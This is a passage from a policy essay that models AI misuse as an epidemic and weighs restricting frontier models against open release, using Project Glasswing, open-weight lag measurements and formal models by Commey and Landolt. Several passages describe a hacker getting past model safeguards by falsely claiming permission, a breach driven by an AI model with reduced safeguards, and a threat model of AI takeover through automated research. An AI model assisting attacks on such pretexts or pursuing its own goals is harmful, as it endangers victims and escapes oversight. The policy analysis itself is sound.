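Some of the best figures on misuse come from reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's CyberTipline receives these reports from the public and from online companies. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. An earlier version of NCMEC's page gave a total of 1.5 million for 2025, but NCMEC said that 1.1 million of these came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on.

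Even the lower figure is a poor guide to the number of misusers. In more than 200,000 of the reports, NCMEC could not tell how anyone had used AI. About 12,000 more concerned abuse material that companies had found in training data. About 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts the CyberTipline's total for 2025 at 21.3 million reports, so only about 2% were linked to AI.

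The British figures are similar. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that IWF staff dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports that year, 7% more than in 2024. AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. AI is therefore adding to an already very large workload, but so far it accounts for a small part of it.

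That part is changing quickly. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Images and videos together rose by only 14%, so the number of still images fell if the two years' counts are comparable. But the IWF (2026) found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Children are also reporting more suspected fakes of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, though not all of these images necessarily involved AI.

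Overload already affects which cases the police pursue. In Our Rescue's *Sounding the Alarm*, a retired investigator from Pennsylvania says that his colleagues often have to put cases with suspected live victims first and leave others unaddressed. The overload also has causes other than misuse. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026) describes testimony that Meta's automated detection tools overwhelm investigators with "junk" reports. Filtering those reports better would free up time without restricting AI models.

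Software security has a similar bottleneck. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws, and its analysts add details that help defenders decide what to fix first. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026), and since 15 April 2026 NIST has automatically added details only for flaws that meet its priority criteria. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

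Defenders often find the flaws that get reported, so more reports don't necessarily mean more attacks. The number of reports also began growing well before AI models became good at finding flaws. The backlog still matters in the mapping where machines are the infected, because machines stay susceptible for longer if defenders take longer to learn which flaws are urgent.

These figures show that the people who respond to misuse have little spare capacity. Most of the numbers are still rising, so they don't show a wave with a peak. Lowering a peak helps if the workload will later fall. If it will keep growing, hotlines and security teams need more staff and better tools regardless of when a restriction starts.

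Suppose, though, that a wave is coming and that responders can cope with a fixed number of misusers at once. To keep prevalence below a limit, Di Lauro and colleagues suggest letting immunity build up until prevalence reaches the limit, then intervening. In the example with 10,000 potential misusers, a limit of 1,000 active at once would mean starting the restriction after about 2,300 people have taken up the misuse. The second wave would peak at about 530 active misusers, and about 7,000 people would take up the misuse in total, 300 fewer than with the restriction that minimises the peak.

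Limited capacity can also be a reason to act early. Di Lauro and colleagues point out that contact tracing may control a small outbreak but becomes less effective per case once there are too many infections for the available staff. Police work may have the same weakness. Investigators might be able to break up a forum of 50 misusers but not one of 5,000. An early restriction that keeps the number manageable could then prevent more misuse than a later one, even though waiting is better in the basic SIR model.

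### The conditions for waiting

The advice to wait depends on four conditions:

1. Misuse spreads mainly by contact. If most people start independently, having fewer active misusers does not reduce the number of new ones. A temporary restriction then delays those who have yet to start, and the total is the same whenever it begins. Contact may also work differently from infection. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues note that hearing an idea from a second person often has more effect than hearing it from the first. If people need several such contacts before they take up a misuse, keeping it rare might stop it altogether, which would favour early action.

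2. The pool of active misusers shrinks during the restriction. Suppose that nobody new starts and that misusers stop at a constant rate. If they remain active for a month on average, only 5% are still active after a three-month restriction. If they remain active for two years on average, 88% are, and the wave resumes almost where it left off.

3. Immunity lasts. People who give up the misuse must not return to it, and patched machines must stay protected, or the susceptible pool refills.

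4. The restriction binds and then ends. While it is in force, it must keep most newcomers from getting the model or a substitute, even though copies are already in circulation. It must also be impossible or too costly to maintain, because a restriction that can last should start at once.

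## The case for restricting early to give defenders time

A restriction that only postpones misuse can still be worthwhile if defenders use the extra time to prepare. On this view, a developer should restrict a dangerous model before anyone else has a copy, because preparation does the most good before misuse has spread.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but once a developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls fast. Within a couple of years, a high-end gaming chip can often do what once needed a world-class computing cluster. Toner calls the time between an ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what misusers will soon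 be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner offers this as an alternative to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had recommended pursuing nonproliferation by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Toner shares their worry about terrorists and hackers but expects the policy to fail, because it tries to control a fixed level of ability that keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

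Toner supports short delays. Defenders have more time to prepare if developers keep their most capable models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Defenders also gain time if they see a dangerous ability coming and start preparing sooner, so she welcomes companies' trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons.

Much of the preparation Toner has in mind does not require AI. Governments could prepare for hacking by training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, and by planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. They could prepare for biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and funding vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and means these only as examples. Such measures matter for attempts at mass harm, where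 every month of preparation may lower the chance that an attempt succeeds.

She also admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

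### Why delay favours the earliest start

Toner's goal corresponds to a later average time of infection, though she does not use an epidemic model. To achieve that delay, Di Lauro and colleagues advise intervening at the first sign of transmission. A restriction before release begins even earlier.

Restricting early looks like a poor choice if judged only by the peak or the total. In the worked example with R0 = 2, halting transmission after 1% of the population had caught the disease barely changed either. But the example assumed that people could become immune only by catching the disease.

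Suppose instead that the infected are compromised computers, and that owners patch a fifth of all machines before the first attack. The same formulas then start from S = 0.8 rather than S = 1, so the constant is 0.8 − ln(0.8)/2 = 0.9116. The peak is 0.9116 − 0.8466 = 0.065, so at most 6.5% of machines are compromised at once. Attackers compromise 51% of machines in total. If owners patch half the machines first, there is no epidemic.

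These figures are calculated from the SIR equations, not taken from a published result. In the earlier table, a complete halt timed perfectly to lower the peak brought it down to 7.7%, and one timed perfectly to lower the total brought that down to 50%. Patching a fifth of machines in advance produces a lower peak than the first halt and a total almost as low as the second, and it doesn't require knowing how far the attack has spread. There is no trade-off between peak and total because patching in advance lowers both.

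The argument for restricting early is weaker for deepfakes, which have no equivalent of a patch. Schools, police and websites could use the time to prepare to detect fakes and remove them sooner, which would reduce the harm from each one. But delay does not make potential misusers immune, and nothing suggests that fewer people would want to make deepfakes after it.

### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

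Software security already relies on head starts. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and waits about 90 days before publishing it, so that users can install a fix first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this custom protects people less now that attackers can use AI to find the same flaw themselves. A better model can still give defenders a head start, but only if a laboratory lets them use it first.

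Landolt and colleagues describe the laboratory's decision as a game between the laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and commits to a release date. It can give a new model to the defender and the attacker at once, give it to the defender immediately and the attacker some weeks later, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then compete week by week over the same software flaws, each making the best possible moves given the laboratory's decision.

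The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw), or derive an exploit from a patch the defender has shipped. Each attempt at a step takes a week, and its chance of success depends on the player's model. Once the attacker has an exploit, each week's attack does damage in proportion to the share of unpatched machines. The laboratory wants to keep this damage low, but it also counts each week it holds the model back as a loss.

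A better model speeds up both sides, but the attacker has fewer steps to complete. The paper adds up the expected wait at each step for a single flaw to estimate how long each side takes with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws. An attacker with Mythos Preview has an exploit after about 7 weeks, while a defender with the same model ships a patch after about 10. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, writing an exploit independently takes nearly 12 weeks, so the defender ships first.

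The full game confirms this. When both sides have the same model, moving from GPT-4o, the weakest of the five models in the study, to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changes the defender's losses. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker is one model behind, the frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's losses shrink by more than a quarter. Withholding the model from everyone does not have this effect, because the defender loses the better tool too, so the game supports giving defenders early access rather than secrecy in general.

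The best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. If machines installed the patch at the game's rate of about 11% a week, two weeks would protect 22% of them, provided the patch was ready on the first day. That is slightly more than the fifth in the SIR example, so even a short window could be valuable for a flaw that defenders already knew how to fix. Two weeks would usually be too little for a flaw they had yet to find.

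The benefit of a head start is more certain than its ideal length. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how quickly models help with each step, so they asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate the chances of success from test results. When they varied these estimates to reflect the panel's disagreement, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But its ideal length depends heavily on the cost of delay. They had no data on that cost, so they picked a value from the range in which the laboratory faces a real choice. The game also has only one laboratory, but in practice a rival can end the head start by publishing an equally capable model.

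It also has only one attacker, so misuse cannot spread by imitation. The case for restricting early does not require misuse to be contagious, and in this respect it needs weaker assumptions than the case for waiting.

### How long the buffer lasts

A laboratory can make the buffer last only until a rival publishes an equivalent model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how long this takes for hacking capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched leading open-weight models with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It found a lag of four to seven months, while internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found six to ten.

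One of their two tests consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst could solve to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The other test used simulated computer networks, including one where a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

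AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. The researchers did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so they may have slightly underestimated what those models can do. The results also do not cover other dangers, such as biological weapons. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. A lag measured on older models could not show how soon an open-weight model would match those two.

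The next open-weight models came quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best closed models achieved it in about 20 of 41 tasks. Three weeks after the assessment came out, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3.

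In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) estimate that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so those models date from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues instead treat GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview, which would make the lag less than five months. The two estimates differ on whether an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview by the end of August, but both put the lag at months rather than years.

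Measurements of general ability give similar figures and no steady trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of a lag of about three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) found an average lag of four months since the start of the year. The most recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The narrowing that AISI found for hacking may therefore not continue.

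The 24-week head start in the game is about five and a half months, near the middle of AISI's range. A laboratory could plan for a head start of that length without being sure of getting it.

### GPT-2 and Project Glasswing

OpenAI tried an early restriction in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then, two recent computer science graduates had published their own model of the same size.

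Landolt and colleagues mention this staged release as a forerunner of their approach, but OpenAI first gave a weaker model to the public, while a defender-first window gives the strongest model to selected people. The extra time was also harder to use, because no patch could protect readers from misleading text.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is much closer to the game. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 the company published a 244-page document about the model but did not intend to release the model to the public. It launched Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

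Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. The model also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

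In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later. If GLM-5.3 is as capable as Fasano and colleagues believe, the first partners had nearly five months to prepare, the new ones had less than three, and everyone outside the programme had only the warning.

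### The objection that unused time is worth nothing

Flaws took much longer to fix than to find, and finding them protects users only once they are fixed. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code much of the internet relies on. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. For flaws of every severity, the public dashboard that Openwall (2026) quotes showed 1,596 reports and 97 known patches. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others need to check its claims.

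Volunteers maintain many of these projects. Some told Anthropic that they couldn't keep up and asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the patch. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation, describes the same bottleneck beyond these projects. Organisations now take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to resolve a flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Attackers now exploit newly published flaws in less than a day on average.

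A patch can even help attackers if it reaches them before it reaches users. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them in an update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). A fix published near the end of a window may therefore reach attackers just as they get a model that can exploit it. To benefit fully from the time, defenders need patches to be installed, not just written, before the window closes.

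If defenders did nothing with the extra months, restricting early would only delay misuse, as in the SIR example with a halt at 1%. The objection would then be right, except that victims would still benefit from being harmed later rather than sooner.

The figures for Glasswing do not show that, however. Anthropic counted the patches about six weeks after the project began, halfway through the usual 90 days, and expected many more to follow. It also thought it had missed some, because maintainers do not always announce a fix. Companies that repair their own code were much faster. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla's 271 repairs also show that a well-staffed organisation can achieve real protection with a few weeks of access.

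Defenders' slowness is also a reason to give them more time. Henry Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The game somewhat supports this. The median best head start was 25 weeks for the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o4-mini, when both sides needed many weeks to get anything done, and 12 weeks for the step to Mythos Preview.

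But a laboratory cannot extend the window past the date when a rival publishes, so after that only faster patching helps. Landolt and colleagues found that the speed of writing and testing patches affected the success of attacks more than any other ability in their model. Funding maintainers could therefore help as much as additional weeks of delay. Aspen Digital goes further, arguing that the US government should concentrate on helping defenders instead of restricting models. Toner's argument supports doing both, since she thinks delay is useful only alongside large, urgent projects to prepare. In June, Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

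Events since August have not settled how much the head start achieved. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. "Black October" then brought a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software. At the end of that month, Lambert still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

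The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release have at least two possible explanations. The danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, in which case the delay made little difference. Or the delay may have worked by giving defenders time to repair enough important software. It would help to check how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit already had patches before 28 August.

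## The case that restriction delays the wrong people

A head start protects defenders only if attackers cannot get a comparable model some other way. Attackers with money or state backing often can get one, while small hospitals and volunteers who maintain open-source software usually cannot. A restriction may therefore delay defenders longer than it delays the most dangerous attackers.

On this view, the effect of a restriction depends on how soon each group can find a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives it a comparable capability, and little on whether misuse is rising, peaking or falling.

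### Marginal risk

The argument grew out of the idea of marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues propose estimating it in six steps: naming the threat and likely attackers, describing the existing risk, describing existing defences, looking for evidence that open models make things worse, asking how easily defences could adapt, and stating the remaining assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Researchers had shown, for example, that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet.

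A February 2024 assessment rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for security flaws but considerable for sexual deepfakes. Attackers had used other automated tools to find flaws for years, and defenders could use the models too. For deepfakes, users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, people without expertise can then use the result, and many such models run on a laptop or even a phone. The low rating for flaw-finding assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, an assumption that the models of 2026 have made doubtful.

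Any such estimate depends on the baseline. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with open and closed models that people could already use, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. OpenAI relied more on this comparison than it had for earlier releases, because it could do little after releasing the weights. Other developers may choose a different baseline, since *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found their safety policies inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available.

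The choice matters because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each increase the risk by 5% over the one before, each developer can be right that its own model adds little, but the total risk rises by 63%. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with earlier open-weight releases as a justification for new ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that standards could also fall suddenly if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow.

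Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps do not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or account for the downsides of withholding a model. They also do not discuss how long a restriction delays anyone.

### A race for substitutes

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds both to a mathematical model with three groups of people:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a foreign model.
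- Opportunistic misusers do not look for substitutes, but some will misuse a model that is free and easy to get.
- Defenders are the many separate maintainers and organisations that protect software.

Under a restriction, adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute. Commey assumes that a group still looking has the same chance of finding one in the next week, however long it has already looked. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution. If λ (lambda) is the rate per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of finding a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). When a group has several routes to a substitute, their rates add.

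In the baseline version, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. These values are illustrative, not measured.

Commey then adds up the time each group spends with the capability, counting later years for less. If ρ (rho) is the discount rate, the result is:

discounted access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

With the baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, this comes to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. If the developer releases the weights immediately, both groups get 2.86 years. The value increases with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

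This comes close to restating the assumption that one group is faster, and Commey calls the mathematical results elementary. The results are more useful for showing what a release adds. After a year of restriction at the baseline rates, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so an immediate release would have helped defenders more than adversaries. But it would have helped opportunistic misusers most, since almost none of them would have found a substitute.

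Restriction can also hold back adversaries more than defenders. In an example from Commey, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries (at a rate of 1.5, against 0.2), so release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability after a year as to defenders'. Nobody has measured either rate. The lag between closed and open-weight models does not measure them, because it does not show when a particular group can actually use a substitute.

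The model also leaves out events that give both groups a substitute at once, though the most likely substitute may be another developer's open-weight model, which adversaries and defenders can download on the same day. If such a release arrives after six months on average, in addition to the routes already in the baseline, adding it to Commey's formula cuts the adversaries' advantage from about two months to nine days. This calculation extends the formula and is not one of Commey's results. When rivals publish often, restriction does little harm to defenders but also does little to delay adversaries.

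### When release becomes better than control

Besides adversaries' access, the comparison includes the benefits of release, such as privacy, competition and better defence, and its drawbacks, such as opportunistic misuse and copies that nobody can recall. Commey combines all of these in a simplified version of the model where harm rises in proportion to capability.

Suppose that adversaries would do harm worth 100 units if they had the model permanently from the first day, and that the other effects of release are worth a net 25 units. Those effects offset a quarter of the harm, leaving a share θ (theta) of 0.75. Release is better than control if adversaries' λ is above this threshold:

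λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

With ρ = 0.35, the threshold is 1.05, or an average wait of about eleven months. If adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that, control prevents too little of their harm to justify giving up the 25 units. If the other effects are worth 50 units, release is better when the average wait is under 34 months, but if they are worth only 10, release is better only when the wait is under four months.

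The threshold does not always exist. If opportunistic misuse and irreversibility outweigh the benefits of release, control is better no matter how fast adversaries find substitutes. If the benefits are larger than all the harm adversaries could do, release is better even if they would never find a substitute.

The extreme case is a state that already has an equivalent model. Restricting another model does not change what that state can do, so the restriction can be justified only by the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents.

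The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face shows how defenders can end up with less access to AI models than an attacker. The company's response team had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder to analyse, but commercial models refused requests that contained real attack commands, so the team had to use the open-weight model GLM-5.2. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The defender therefore relied on public weights that the attacker did not need. Commey cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The case also concerns safeguards on hosted models more than a decision to withhold weights, and an open-weight substitute was already available.

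### The chance that a defender-first window works

A defender-first window succeeds in Commey's model if the selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the window never closed. The rest of the expression accounts for the date the window closes.

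In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then succeeds with a probability of about 0.11. Extending the window forever would barely raise this, to one in nine, because adversaries nearly always find a substitute long before the year is over. Doubling the speed at which defenders deploy would raise it to about 0.20.

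In the more favourable baseline, defenders need about five months on average and adversaries just over a year. By the same formula, a two-week window like the one Z.ai gave its partners for GLM-5.3 would succeed 9% of the time, and the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview would succeed 58% of the time. The formula describes a single deployment. For a programme that repairs thousands of separate flaws, one can read these figures as the expected share of repairs finished in time, so even the two-week window may still be useful.

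Commey's view and the case for early restriction both favour a head start for selected defenders when defenders are quick and substitutes are slow to arrive. They differ on whether defenders outside the selected group lose more by waiting than everyone gains from the protection.

### Results for 2,048 sets of assumptions

The full model compares four policies for releasing an AI system. Controlled access keeps the system on the developer's servers or limits it to approved users. A defender-first window gives defenders access before the public release. Safeguarded open weights come with refusals that a sophisticated user can remove but a casual user may not. Minimally restricted weights come without those refusals. In the full model, a large gap between adversaries and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one.

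Commey ran the model for the baseline and then for 2,048 other combinations of 13 inputs, such as the rates of substitution and the amount of opportunistic misuse. Welfare is benefit minus harm on an arbitrary scale, so a less negative number is better.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of the 2,048 combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
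| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguarded open weights are best in 43.6% of the combinations Commey tested, but this is not the probability that they are the right policy. Commey chose a range for each input and spread the combinations evenly across those ranges, and nothing indicates that the real values are equally likely to fall anywhere in them, or inside them at all. With narrower ranges, controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations, and with wider ones in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The defender-first window is best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them its lead is less than 0.01.

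In the model, whether controlled access is best depends much more on how many casual misusers a release would create than on how quickly adversaries find substitutes, even though the whole argument rests on the speed of substitution. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is lowest and 38.2% when it is highest. It is best in 25.3% of combinations in the quarter of the range where adversaries find substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% in the fastest quarter.

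In the model's baseline, a defender-first window is slightly better than immediate release, even though adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. This counts against using the model to oppose all restriction. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is so close to the two-year limit set in advance.

Commey also examined what happens if people need time to put published weights to use. Immediate safeguarded release then beats the window only if defenders can use the model to protect systems before adversaries can use it to attack them. Defenders may well be slower, since a patch takes more steps than an attack. Some defenders also lack the hardware. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the model but not run it.

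None of these results involves contagion. Commey assumes that actors acquire the capability independently, without learning from one another. An adversary's chance of finding a substitute therefore does not depend on how many others already have one, whereas new infections in the SIR model depend on how many people are already infected. Opportunistic misuse in Commey's model starts at a fixed level on the day of release and stays there, so, apart from discounting, a year without public access prevents a year's worth of it whenever that year falls. Without contagion, the model produces no wave and no trade-off between peak and total size, so it cannot be used to test the epidemic view.

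### Whether attackers already have what they need

Commey leaves the speed of substitution open, but Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, treats it as settled, at least for hacking. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to strengthen computer security instead. He thinks they should prepare for a world where everyone has a model as capable as Mythos running on a desktop computer.

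His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who used AI to hack at least 14 companies. Researchers obtained the hacker's files and found that he had given two models only vague instructions, leaving them to look for weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. He told them he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged a single violation of its rules and the other flagged nine.

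However, the hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can be weak, but it doesn't show that open-weight models had replaced those models. Uren believes a model such as Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, could now do the same work. Even if he is right, a model that can do routine hacking can't necessarily find new flaws in well-defended software. He grants that Kimi 2.5, the open-weight model he discusses in most detail, was worse at finding and exploiting flaws than the closed models of its time.

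The lag of several months that AISI measured also means a delay could help, even if restriction eventually fails. Uren accepts similar reasoning about policing. In the same column, he defends police operations against criminal networks that return within months, because the criminals have to spend time and effort rebuilding their tools.

### Who else a delay keeps waiting

*Beware delaying public deployment* adds safety researchers, policymakers and the public to the list of people whom a delay affects. It appeared in mid-2026, when Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public. Its argument concerns the gap between the AI that companies use themselves and the AI that everyone else can see.

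The essay emphasises the danger of an AI that pursues its own goals, or those of a few people, and takes over. If companies use such an AI to automate their research, it can shape the goals of its successors long before any of them reaches the public, so testing models just before public release would come too late. Meanwhile, outsiders would be studying an older model and underestimating how fast the technology was advancing. Giving access only to selected partners, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, would miss most of the benefit of public release. The essay therefore advises against delaying public deployment unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

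Plausibly the biggest drawback of public models, as the essay itself notes, is that they help other developers speed up their AI research, which leaves less time to make the technology safe. The essay also acknowledges that delay is good for reducing misuse in the near term, but that its effect is unclear over roughly one to five years and probably bad after that.

The essay argues mainly against secrecy, so it only partly supports publishing weights. Public deployment includes hosted access, which closes much of the gap while the weights stay private, though researchers who need to examine or retrain the model would still lose something.

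### Waiting for the first serious attack

In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter in favour of open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 signatories and quotes the letter's claim that closed models are "not inherently safe", since people can breach or misuse them too. The blogger Scott Alexander responded in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He is neutral about open weights and doubts they will last, but opposes spending political effort on an early ban.

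He reasons that societies resist preparing for disasters and then react strongly once a small one occurs. Campaigners should therefore press for action in advance only when waiting for the first warning would be too late. Hacking does not meet this condition, since governments would act long before it destroyed the internet. He thinks bioterrorism probably doesn't either. On Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and an attack that killed two people with AI's help would be enough to get open weights banned.

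This is advice to act late, as in the epidemic view, but the reasons are political and have nothing to do with overshoot.

Alexander himself raises the best counterargument, that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no warning arrives. Suppose AI takes a year to go from doubling the effectiveness of attacks to multiplying it a thousandfold. If attempts occur independently about once every two years, the chance of no attempts in that year is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If they average three a year, the chance is 5%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and he thinks hacking alone would be enough to alarm governments.

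A warning also has to lead to a ban before the next, more dangerous model is released. The ban would not remove existing copies, and developers in other countries could still publish models.

### Rare attacks have no epidemic curve

Suppose only 20 people in the world would try to start a pandemic, each tries once every 20 years on average, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Together they would average one attempt a year, so the expected number of successes is 0.001 a year. The chance of at least one success in a decade is about 1%.

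If the attackers act independently, the expected number of attempts is the same every year. One attempt does not recruit more attackers, and a pool of 20 potential attackers is far too small to shrink smoothly and predictably. There is therefore no wave to flatten, no herd-immunity threshold and no overshoot. The actual record would probably show no attempts for decades, followed perhaps by a catastrophic one.

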